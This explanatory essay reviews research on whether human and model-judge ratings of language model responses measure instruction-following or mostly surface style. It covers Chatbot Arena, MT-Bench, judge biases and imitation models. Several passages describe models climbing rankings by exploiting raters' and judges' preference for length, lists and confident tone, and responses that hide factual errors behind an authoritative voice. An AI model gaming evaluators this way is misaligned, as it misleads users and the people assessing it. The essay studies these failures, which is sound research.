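# Whether human and model-judge ratings of language model responses measure instruction-following and generalisation

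## How responses are rated and what the ratings are taken to show

A language model takes in a piece of text, called a prompt, and writes a response. To find out which of two models is better, one can give both the same prompts and compare their responses. This is easy when a prompt has one right answer, as a sum or a multiple-choice question does, because a program can check the response against an answer key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for language models) and found that 81.3% relied on exact matching of this kind, at least in part.

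Much of what people ask language models to do has no answer key. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. One sample prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. An older method scores a response by its similarity to a reference answer, but two good stories about the bear may share hardly a phrase, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismissed such measures as ineffective for open-ended questions. The remaining option is to have somebody read the response and say how good it is.

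Researchers disagree about whether these ratings show that a model follows instructions, including kinds it was not trained on, or mostly that it writes pleasantly and at some length.

### Scores and comparisons

Evaluators rate responses either by giving each one a numerical score or by comparing them in pairs. Ouyang's contractors scored responses from 1 to 7 and also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or declares a tie if that is allowed. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent.

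The best-known source of comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads the responses of two unnamed models and votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, preferred comparisons to scores because it is hard to get many strangers to score by the same standard. One person may give a response a 7 and another a 5, but both can say which of two responses they like better. The drawback is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring each response separately takes fewer judgments, though Zheng and colleagues warn that scores can miss small differences between two responses.

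The evaluator may be a person, here called a rater, or another language model prompted to score or compare responses, called a model judge or LLM-as-a-judge. Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained about 40 contractors as raters, while the Arena had votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. Many other studies hire crowd raters online, who usually aren't experts in the subject. Model judges are appealing because they are fast and cheap. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used model judges at least in part and 13.0% used human ratings.

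### One judge call, from prompt to verdict

The standard pairwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues opens with fixed instructions to be impartial and to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. The user's question and the two responses, labelled A and B, follow these instructions. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

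In one published case, GPT-4 judged two answers to a school arithmetic problem about the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answered $115 and assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 calculated the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose B. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when the researchers asked it the question separately. The researchers think the assistants' responses misled GPT-4 when it was judging them. The final tally counts this verdict as a win for B, just as it would count a sound one.

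The order in which responses are shown can also affect a model judge's preference. When GPT-4 compared two responses about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first. The usual precaution is to run the comparison twice with the order swapped, count a win only if the same response wins both times, and record any other result as a tie. This reduces the effect of order but doesn't prevent the judge from making arithmetic errors.

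### From votes to a ranking

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and votes only come in pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each system a strength score, and if model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose model A has strength a = 1.2 and model B has strength b = 0.4. Then b − a is −0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so A should win roughly 69 comparisons in 100. The prediction depends only on the gap between the strengths, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. If a third model C has strength −0.1, its gap to A is 1.3 and A should beat it about 79% of the time, even if no voter saw the two side by side. In practice, the software starts with the votes and looks for the strengths that fit them best.

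According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), estimating a model's strength from votes assumes that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) deny that preferences between texts are transitive. They also point out that votes come without reasons. A model's estimated strength therefore reflects how often people chose it, but not why.

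The same formula is used in training. A newly trained language model only continues text, and developers turn it into an assistant in stages. The first stage, instruction tuning, is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. Next, their contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of a larger set of prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. It gives each response a number, and the difference between two numbers is the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards in place of strengths, so a gap of 0.8 again means odds of about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that a reward model scores each response by itself, unlike a pairwise judge. *Rethinking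 Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats this use of the formula as less straightforward than ranking chatbots, where the models compete directly against each other.

In the last stage, preference optimisation, developers train the assistant to produce responses that raters or model judges prefer. Ouyang's team did this by maximising the reward model's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned version. Ratings are therefore used to train the model as well as to evaluate it. If raters are biased towards long or confident responses, this stage will teach the model to write them.

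### What a rating would have to show

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define instruction-following as reading an open-ended instruction correctly and keeping to its stated requirements. They distinguish it from superficial qualities such as an engaging tone. From here on, "surface quality" means length, formatting, tone, confidence and fluency, as distinct from correctness and compliance. An instruction is "checkable" if a program can verify whether a response fulfils it, which is possible for "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", an example from Ouyang and colleagues, but not for a request for a moving eulogy.

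Generalisation means following instructions of kinds that were absent or rare in training. Ouyang's team saw early signs of it when their model could summarise computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in the training data, which was more than 96% English. They took this as a hint that the model had learned the general notion of following instructions, but they had tried examples informally and had not counted how often it succeeded. A good response can also come from memorisation, where the model gives a response it learned for a familiar prompt without using what the instruction says. On a familiar prompt, generalisation and memorisation can produce the same text, which makes them hard to tell apart.

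Whether a rating can show any of this depends on its validity, which people often confuse with reliability. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote the question "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, draw the same distinction in terms of error. Random error reduces reliability by making repeated ratings differ, while systematic error reduces validity by pushing them all in the same direction.

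Model judges can be highly reliable but have little validity. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Yet Qwen 3 8B split its verdicts about 69 to 31 between the two positions in which responses were shown. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have split them 50–50.

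*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that gives the same verdict whatever changes to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Under its test, a valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being measured unchanged, and changes it when an edit alters that quality. The seven judges tested kept their verdicts for 94.5% of the first kind of edit but changed them for only 31.9% of the second. The same test can be applied to instruction-following, but the figures don't carry over because the task was to spot scientific claims that overreach their evidence.

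One way to check a model judge is to compare its ratings with people's. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive an analysis was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. That may be true, but the three annotators barely agreed on exact scores, so a weak correlation with their average is hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues argue more generally that agreement with human ratings supports a judge's validity only if the human ratings are themselves valid.

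Whether ratings are valid evidence also depends on the claim they are used to support. A thousand votes might be excellent evidence that users prefer model A but poor evidence that it follows instructions better. Feuer and colleagues complain that papers report mainly wins scored by a model judge, then claim better instruction-following in the abstract. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of validity.

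In an invented example, the instruction is to explain in at most 25 words why bread goes stale. Response A is a bit dull and uses 15 words: "After baking, the starch in bread slowly recrystallises, which makes the crumb firm and dry." Response B calls it a great question, gives three bullet points under a bold heading, and ends with a tip about freezing sliced loaves. Everything in B is true, but it is 110 words long, so only A would pass an automatic word count.

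A rater who picks B may have been glad of the freezing tip, so the vote is valid as a report of taste. As a measure of instruction-following it is an error, because B exceeds the limit, and the vote doesn't show whether the rater overlooked the limit or saw it and didn't mind. If ten raters all pick B, their ratings are perfectly reliable but still wrong about which response followed the instruction.

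A vote for A is better evidence that the rater applied the word limit, but it is weaker than it seems, because the rater may just like short answers. To find out, researchers can delete the limit from the instruction and show the same two responses again. B now breaks no rule, so a rater who was applying the limit has a reason to switch, while one who prefers short answers will still choose A. A tie is harder to interpret, because the rater may have decided that B's extra detail made up for breaking the limit, or may have missed the limit and found both responses fine.

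Even a careful vote for A doesn't show whether the model can generalise. Short explanations of stale bread are probably common in training data, so a model might write A whether or not the prompt sets a length limit. Those examples would help much less with a prompt that asked for exactly 17 words, none of them "starch".

### The claims of early 2023

The dispute took off in March 2023 with two small models that almost anyone could afford to copy, both built from Meta's LLaMA models. To make one of them, *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600. Five student authors then compared Alpaca blind with text-davinci-003 (not ChatGPT, as people sometimes assume), and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The authors were surprised by the result and conceded that their evaluation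 might be limited in scale and diversity.

Seventeen days later, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced a 13-billion-parameter model with "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. (LMSYS is the research group that launched Chatbot Arena shortly afterwards.) The figure came from GPT-4, which scored each model's responses to 80 questions, giving each response a mark out of 10. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, a ratio of 92%. But GPT-4 rated Vicuna equal or better on only 45% of the questions. A ratio of totals makes the weaker model look closer than a question-by-question comparison does. By the same method, LLaMA-13B without any tuning got 74% of Vicuna's total, though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of questions. In a footnote to the 90% figure, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

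By June, Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had built Vicuna, had a more careful test, which used a new question set called MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5 at 7.94 out of 10, Vicuna-13B at 6.39 and Alpaca-13B at 4.53. They also tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They argued that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model the style GPT-4 prefers. Zeng and colleagues, citing an imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues, likewise listed an engaging tone among the things a model easily picks up by copying. Yet Zheng's team also found that GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, and recommended model judges on that basis.

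Newer models replaced all of these long ago, but people still disagree about what the ratings show, and there are now three positions. The first is that ratings measure what users want, and that following the instruction is a large part of that. The second is that raters and model judges respond to style more than substance, so a model can rank higher by writing longer and smoother responses. The third is that the prompts are the problem, because most are so familiar from training that a good response can't show whether the model followed the instruction or remembered an answer.

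## The case that ratings measure what users want

Zheng and colleagues noted that users strongly preferred models tuned as assistants to the raw models underneath, yet benchmarks such as MMLU barely distinguished the two. Their example gives LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, the assistant built from it, a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both answered that the money supply would increase, so that question alone would not have shown a difference between them. A follow-up asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA gave "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different words, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's response because LLaMA's was repetitive and had no clear examples.

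They concluded that people's preferences are a "direct measure" of how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation. If an assistant exists to help people, then the goal is to be the one they choose, and an exam score is at best a sign of that. On this view, instruction-following is one of the things users notice. For example, LLaMA lost because it didn't do what the user asked in the follow-up.

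### Model judges and people

Zheng's team wrote MT-Bench to test whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model must write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, from LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4, answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. The team defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen evaluators would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

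With ties left out, GPT-4's judgments matched people's 85% of the time, and people's judgments matched each other's 81% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its judgment. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

The 85% slightly overstates GPT-4's agreement with humans because it excludes ties, which include cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the responses. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models performed similarly to nearly 100% when one was much better.

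Today's leading models have similar ratings. In Arena's overall ranking for 5–11 October 2026, first place had 1525 points and tenth place 1494, according to *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, the first model would beat the tenth only about 54 times in 100. High agreement about GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B is weak evidence of agreement about models this close.

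### Crowd votes and expert votes

Arena visitors might vote carelessly, so Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. These experts didn't know which model wrote which response. They had to fact-check the responses with tools such as search engines, and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

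| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd's agreement with each expert | Experts' agreement with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Chiang's team thought the experts disagreed mostly over prompts with no right answer. The team attributed the crowd's additional disagreements mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

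The agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Suppose there were no ties, and that the crowd picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4% of the time, but with no connection between their choices on any particular pair. Both would pick it in 0.812 × 0.894, or about 73%, of battles, and both would reject it in another 2%. They would therefore agree about 75% of the time by chance, and the actual figure was 72.8%. (Ties would lower the chance figure. The same sum gives 73% for the crowd and the second expert on Llama, and 67% and 71% for the two experts on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The actual figures there were higher, at 77.8%, 73.8% and 83.1%.)

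The win rates are more convincing because experts who checked the facts preferred the same model as the crowd did, and by a larger margin. At least for these unequal pairs, crowd votes put the models in the right order but understated the gap.

### Rankings from different tests

A ranking pools hundreds or thousands of votes, so it can be accurate even when single votes are noisy. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The instructions resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the Arena's, where 1 means exactly the same order. Correcting for response length raised the correlation to 0.98.

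Other tests match human preferences about as closely. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Arena rankings for Arena-Hard-Auto, a test built from Arena users' prompts that costs $20 per evaluation. In *Auto-Arena* (2025), two models debate each other and a committee of model judges picks the winner. The results had a 92% correlation with human preferences across 15 models. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of up to 97% across 66 models.

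These tests use different prompts and judges, so they probably wouldn't reproduce the Arena's ranking if it were just a result of what its visitors happened to ask. But they could match the Arena by sharing its biases. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard", and warn that internet users may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy. They add that model judges often get their high correlations by exploiting cues such as length and lists. AlpacaEval's developers at first didn't correct for length because people showed similar biases, but once the test became a public leaderboard, models could exploit those biases to rank higher.

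### Style as part of a good response

Arena's researchers accept that style sways votes, and they don't see this as simply a fault. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length and formatting strongly affected the ranking. They thought this made sense, because for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Arena expressed the same view in July 2026, writing, "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do."

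A correct response can be hard to search and understand if it is one unbroken block of text. Users also sometimes ask for a particular style. One MT-Bench prompt asks for an "engaging" post about Hawaii. Another asks for an explanation of fiscal and monetary policy, then for the same explanation "like I'm five", an instruction that a dense lecture would break even if it were accurate.

Length can also be a sign of substance. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make a response both longer and better. A statistical correction for length could then remove some of the credit for quality along with the credit for padding.

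This is a good argument when the style helps the reader or the user asked for it, but not when polished writing hides a mistake, which Arena itself calls the deeper worry.

### Prompts nobody has seen before

A fixed test can leak into training data, and a high score may then only show that the model has seen the questions. Visitors to the Arena write their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues sorted these by topic into 600 clusters, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the total. Some topics separated models much better than others. With GPT-4 Turbo judging samples of 30 prompts, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations.

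*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, points out that the models' anonymity also stops people from judging them by reputation.

Developers can't memorise prompts that haven't been written yet, but they can learn what kinds of things Arena's visitors ask and which responses they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that private testing and unequal access to Arena data let some developers do this. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often whoever makes them, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best. That answers a charge of favouritism, but a lab whose models appear more often could still learn more about the voters. Even a new prompt, such as a request for a film recommendation, may be much like thousands of earlier ones.

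### Arena and Scale in 2026

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena, a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualised revenue from these evaluations at $100 million. On 30 July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which scores a new model before enough people have voted on it.

Arena describes AutoEval as a reward model that it trained on millions of past votes. The system takes real prompts and responses from the live site and has a new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses, and the difference in scores becomes a fractional vote, for example 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other. These votes enter the usual Bradley-Terry ranking alongside human votes on other models.

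To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models that came out later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Neither AutoEval nor live votes can distinguish models within 5 points of each other.

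This is probably the best evidence that ratings measure something stable, because the reward model was not trained on votes about the models it ranked. It also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, which did poorly when both responses were strong. But if voters prefer long lists, a reward model will learn that preference as readily as a preference for correct answers. What users consider a good response also changes over time, according to Arena, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have been rising.

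Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Scale AI's rival ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), is meant to reach people in the middle of ordinary chats. The site occasionally offers users a blind comparison between the model they are talking to and another one, then continues the conversation with the response they prefer. Most prompts were fairly easy, and only 12.4% involved coding and 4.0% reasoning. Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on hard prompts, but hard prompts were too rare to affect the ranking much.

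By March 2026, Scale AI ranked the chat version of GPT-5 8th and GPT-5 with medium thinking effort 24th. These rankings may accurately reflect what people want from everyday chat, but they would be a poor guide to which version solves harder problems.

Users also differ in what they want. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single Bradley-Terry ranking can misrepresent people who favour different behaviour. If 60 of 100 voters prefer brief responses and 40 prefer detailed ones, the model that writes briefly ranks first, even though a more detailed model would suit the 40 better.

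### From agreement to validity

Much of this case rests on agreement between evaluators, but two evaluators with the same bias can agree perfectly even when they are often wrong. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which exactly one response follows the instruction, and in 60 of them it is the longer one. A crowd and a model judge that both always pick the longer response will agree on all 100 pairs and be right about 60. A better judge, which picks the response that follows the instruction 90% of the time whatever its length, will agree with the crowd on only 58 pairs. These are 54 of the 60 that the crowd gets right and 4 of the 40 that it gets wrong.

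Zheng's team may have seen a milder version of this in a sample of 3,000 Arena votes. With ties left out, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another 94–96% of the time but with people only 83–87% of the time. The judges may have shared a bias, or people may be inconsistent, which would lower agreement with them even if the judges were unbiased. Another test in the study is easier to interpret. When a response was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 and Claude each wrongly preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Yet GPT-3.5 and Claude had both agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

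A judge can also reproduce a ranking and still be poor at identifying the correct response. *JudgeBench* uses difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4o scored 56.57% on it with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

Human votes are also a weak measure of factual accuracy. In a July 2026 study, Arena extracted more than 2 million factual claims from responses on its site and had search agents estimate how likely each was to be true. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". A long response full of facts can win a vote and still contain errors. Arena now offers a ranking, off by default, that gives factuality a weight of 25%.

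The claim that ratings predict what similar users will choose still holds, because a bias that raters share with those users is not an error when the aim is to predict choices. If visitors like bullet points, a good forecast of their votes must account for that. Model judges also remain a cheap way to approximate a crowd's ranking, as long as the models being ranked aren't too similar in quality and nobody is tuning them to score well with the judge. The evidence only partly supports the claim that votes track correctness. Chiang's experts checked the facts and still favoured the same models as the crowd, but those models were far apart in quality, and the factuality study found a much weaker link between votes and correctness.

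Agreement alone can't show that ratings measure instruction-following. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single preference score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity, and the score also reflects whether a response follows the instruction. Following an instruction can make a response less useful. Their Hawaii prompt, for example, asks for a travel post in which every sentence starts with A. Such a post is likely to be awkward to read, so a voter may prefer one that drops the rule after two sentences, and that vote counts against the model that followed the instruction.

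## The case that raters reward style more than substance

A rater can see within seconds that a response is long, tidy and confident, but checking whether it is true can take ten minutes of searching online. Critics of ratings suspect that most raters don't check. If so, a model could rise in the rankings by learning what a good response looks like, without getting any better at the task.

Much of the early evidence comes from small models like Alpaca and Vicuna, which developers trained to imitate OpenAI's.

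### Models that copied ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT. They used ChatGPT responses that people had already posted online, mainly about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users shared their chats. They varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes).

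They then hired 71 crowd raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw an instruction and two unlabelled responses, one from ChatGPT and one from a copy, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three raters judged the responses to each of 255 prompts, and the majority decided. The team had removed prompts that resembled the training data. They had also removed all coding prompts because they didn't trust crowd raters to check code.

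Raters judged about 70% of the copies' responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean the copies were better overall. If two models were equally good and raters called 40% of the pairs equal, each model would win 30% of the pairs and score 70% on this measure. Still, parity with ChatGPT was remarkable for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2023, and the researchers say it surprised them.

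The copies did much worse on Natural Questions, which asks short factual questions, such as who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-O*. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Training on top of LLaMA | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations lowered the scores, while training on questions like those in the test raised them. Adding more conversations didn't improve results on MMLU or a coding test either. Using a larger base model improved both the test results and the raters' scores.

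The fall from 20 to 15 may not mean that the model lost knowledge. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference, so a model that has learned to answer more chattily could lose points for that alone. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such falls to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. The stronger evidence is that the copies scored far below ChatGPT's 31, although raters thought them about as good.

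To find out what the copies had learned, the team compared the copies' responses with ChatGPT's response to the same prompt. They also compared two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt to show how close a perfect copy could be expected to come.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's response | LLaMA, untrained | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
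| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 20 million tokens, the copies already sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, and by 150 million they used lists almost as it did. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. Both responses open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the copy's is completely wrong, but a rater who had never heard of actor-critic methods would have a hard time telling which was wrong.

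The same study also found that imitation made the models better at following instructions. Untrained LLaMA often ignored what the user asked, while the copies stayed on task. The abstract of the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds that imitation can be useful for teaching models to follow instructions. That version also includes a news summarisation test, scored by word overlap with a reference summary. Training on conversations raised the 13B model's score from 27.3 to 30.7, compared with ChatGPT's 39.9. So the copies improved somewhat at a task where the user supplies the text, but got worse at recalling facts.

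Raters who liked the copies were therefore partly right. The errors they missed were mainly factual, so this study is weaker evidence against ratings of instruction-following than its title suggests. The evidence that they missed factual errors is also indirect, because the benchmarks used different prompts from the human comparison and the team didn't report how many false statements were in the responses the raters saw. The team says only that crowd raters "may miss these errors".

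### Which errors lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for errors in the same responses that people rated. They drew up ten types:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- breaking a formatting or length requirement
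- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request, which they call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

One group of crowd raters marked each type as present or absent in each of 900 responses, and another group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. The responses came from four language models and a set of human-written references, and answered requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

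The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the errors:

score ≈ c − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here c is the predicted score of a response with no errors. Each e is 1 if raters marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. Lasso, the fitting method, sets a weight to zero if it adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual error and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four types were also the rarest.

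A small weight for factual error could mean that people don't much mind false statements or didn't notice them. It could also result from how errors were marked, because crowd raters decided which responses contained them. If the raters overlooked most errors, the regression would compare flawed responses with other flawed responses and show little difference. The study's second experiment suggests that they did overlook most errors.

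As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so they reliably caught this plain failure to follow instructions. But they also marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than others, although showing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make its claims false. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each error.

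### Confident mistakes

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction about tone. One version told the model to write cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to write authoritatively and persuasively. A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language. Crowd raters marked errors as before, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

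| Error | Cautious: crowd / researchers | No tone instruction: crowd / researchers | Assertive: crowd / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 7.1 / 12.5 | 4.3 / 20.3 | 2.2 / 24.6 |
| Inconsistency with the request | 8.5 / 14.6 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 2.6 / 19.3 |
| Irrelevance | 14.6 / 14.6 | 6.3 / 10.2 | 3.9 / 5.3 |
| Formatting or length | 9.0 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 |

As the tone of the responses became more assertive, the researchers found more false statements and the crowd found fewer. The crowd reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate when the tone was cautious, but at less than a tenth of their rate when it was assertive. Complex language had no such effect on the crowd.

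The instructions told raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but raters probably had little time to do so. They earned 60p for each pair of responses, and the median rater made over £13 an hour, so a typical pair can't have taken much more than two and a half minutes. In that time the rater had to read both responses and check them for several kinds of error.

Assertiveness had no significant effect on how the crowd judged formatting or relevance. This matters for instruction-following because "formatting" here covers any length or layout the prompt asked for, which is close to what a checkable instruction tests. A confident tone can make a false date more believable, but it doesn't hide the fact that a response has 110 words when the prompt asked for 25. On this evidence, a rater misled by tone could still judge fairly whether a response kept to a stated limit.

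But raters in the experiment had few violations of explicit limits to find. The researchers found no formatting errors in the assertive responses or in those without a tone instruction. They found errors in 4.2% of the cautious responses, which is probably two responses, since 300 across five versions is about 60 each. Most of the prompts asked for a summary, a description or a guide. The result might have been different if every prompt had included a word limit and two forbidden words.

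A summary that is inconsistent with its source article, for example because it changes a figure, also fails to follow instructions, since the user asked for what the article says. Crowd raters missed most inconsistencies when the tone was assertive, finding them in 2.6% of responses, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. Whether raters catch an error seems to depend on how much work the check takes. A rater can see a missing heading straight away, but has to go back to the article to find a wrong number.

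### Whether assertive responses are better

Across all the responses, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues concede that this doesn't show which causes which. People may score a response highly because it sounds confident, or good responses may sound more confident.

The researchers' own marks give some support to the second explanation. They found 5.3% of the assertive responses irrelevant, compared with 14.6% of the cautious ones, so raters who preferred the assertive responses may have been rewarding help that stayed on topic. These percentages probably represent only three and seven responses. The researchers also found factual errors in 24.6% of the assertive responses and 12.5% of the cautious ones, partly because the cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

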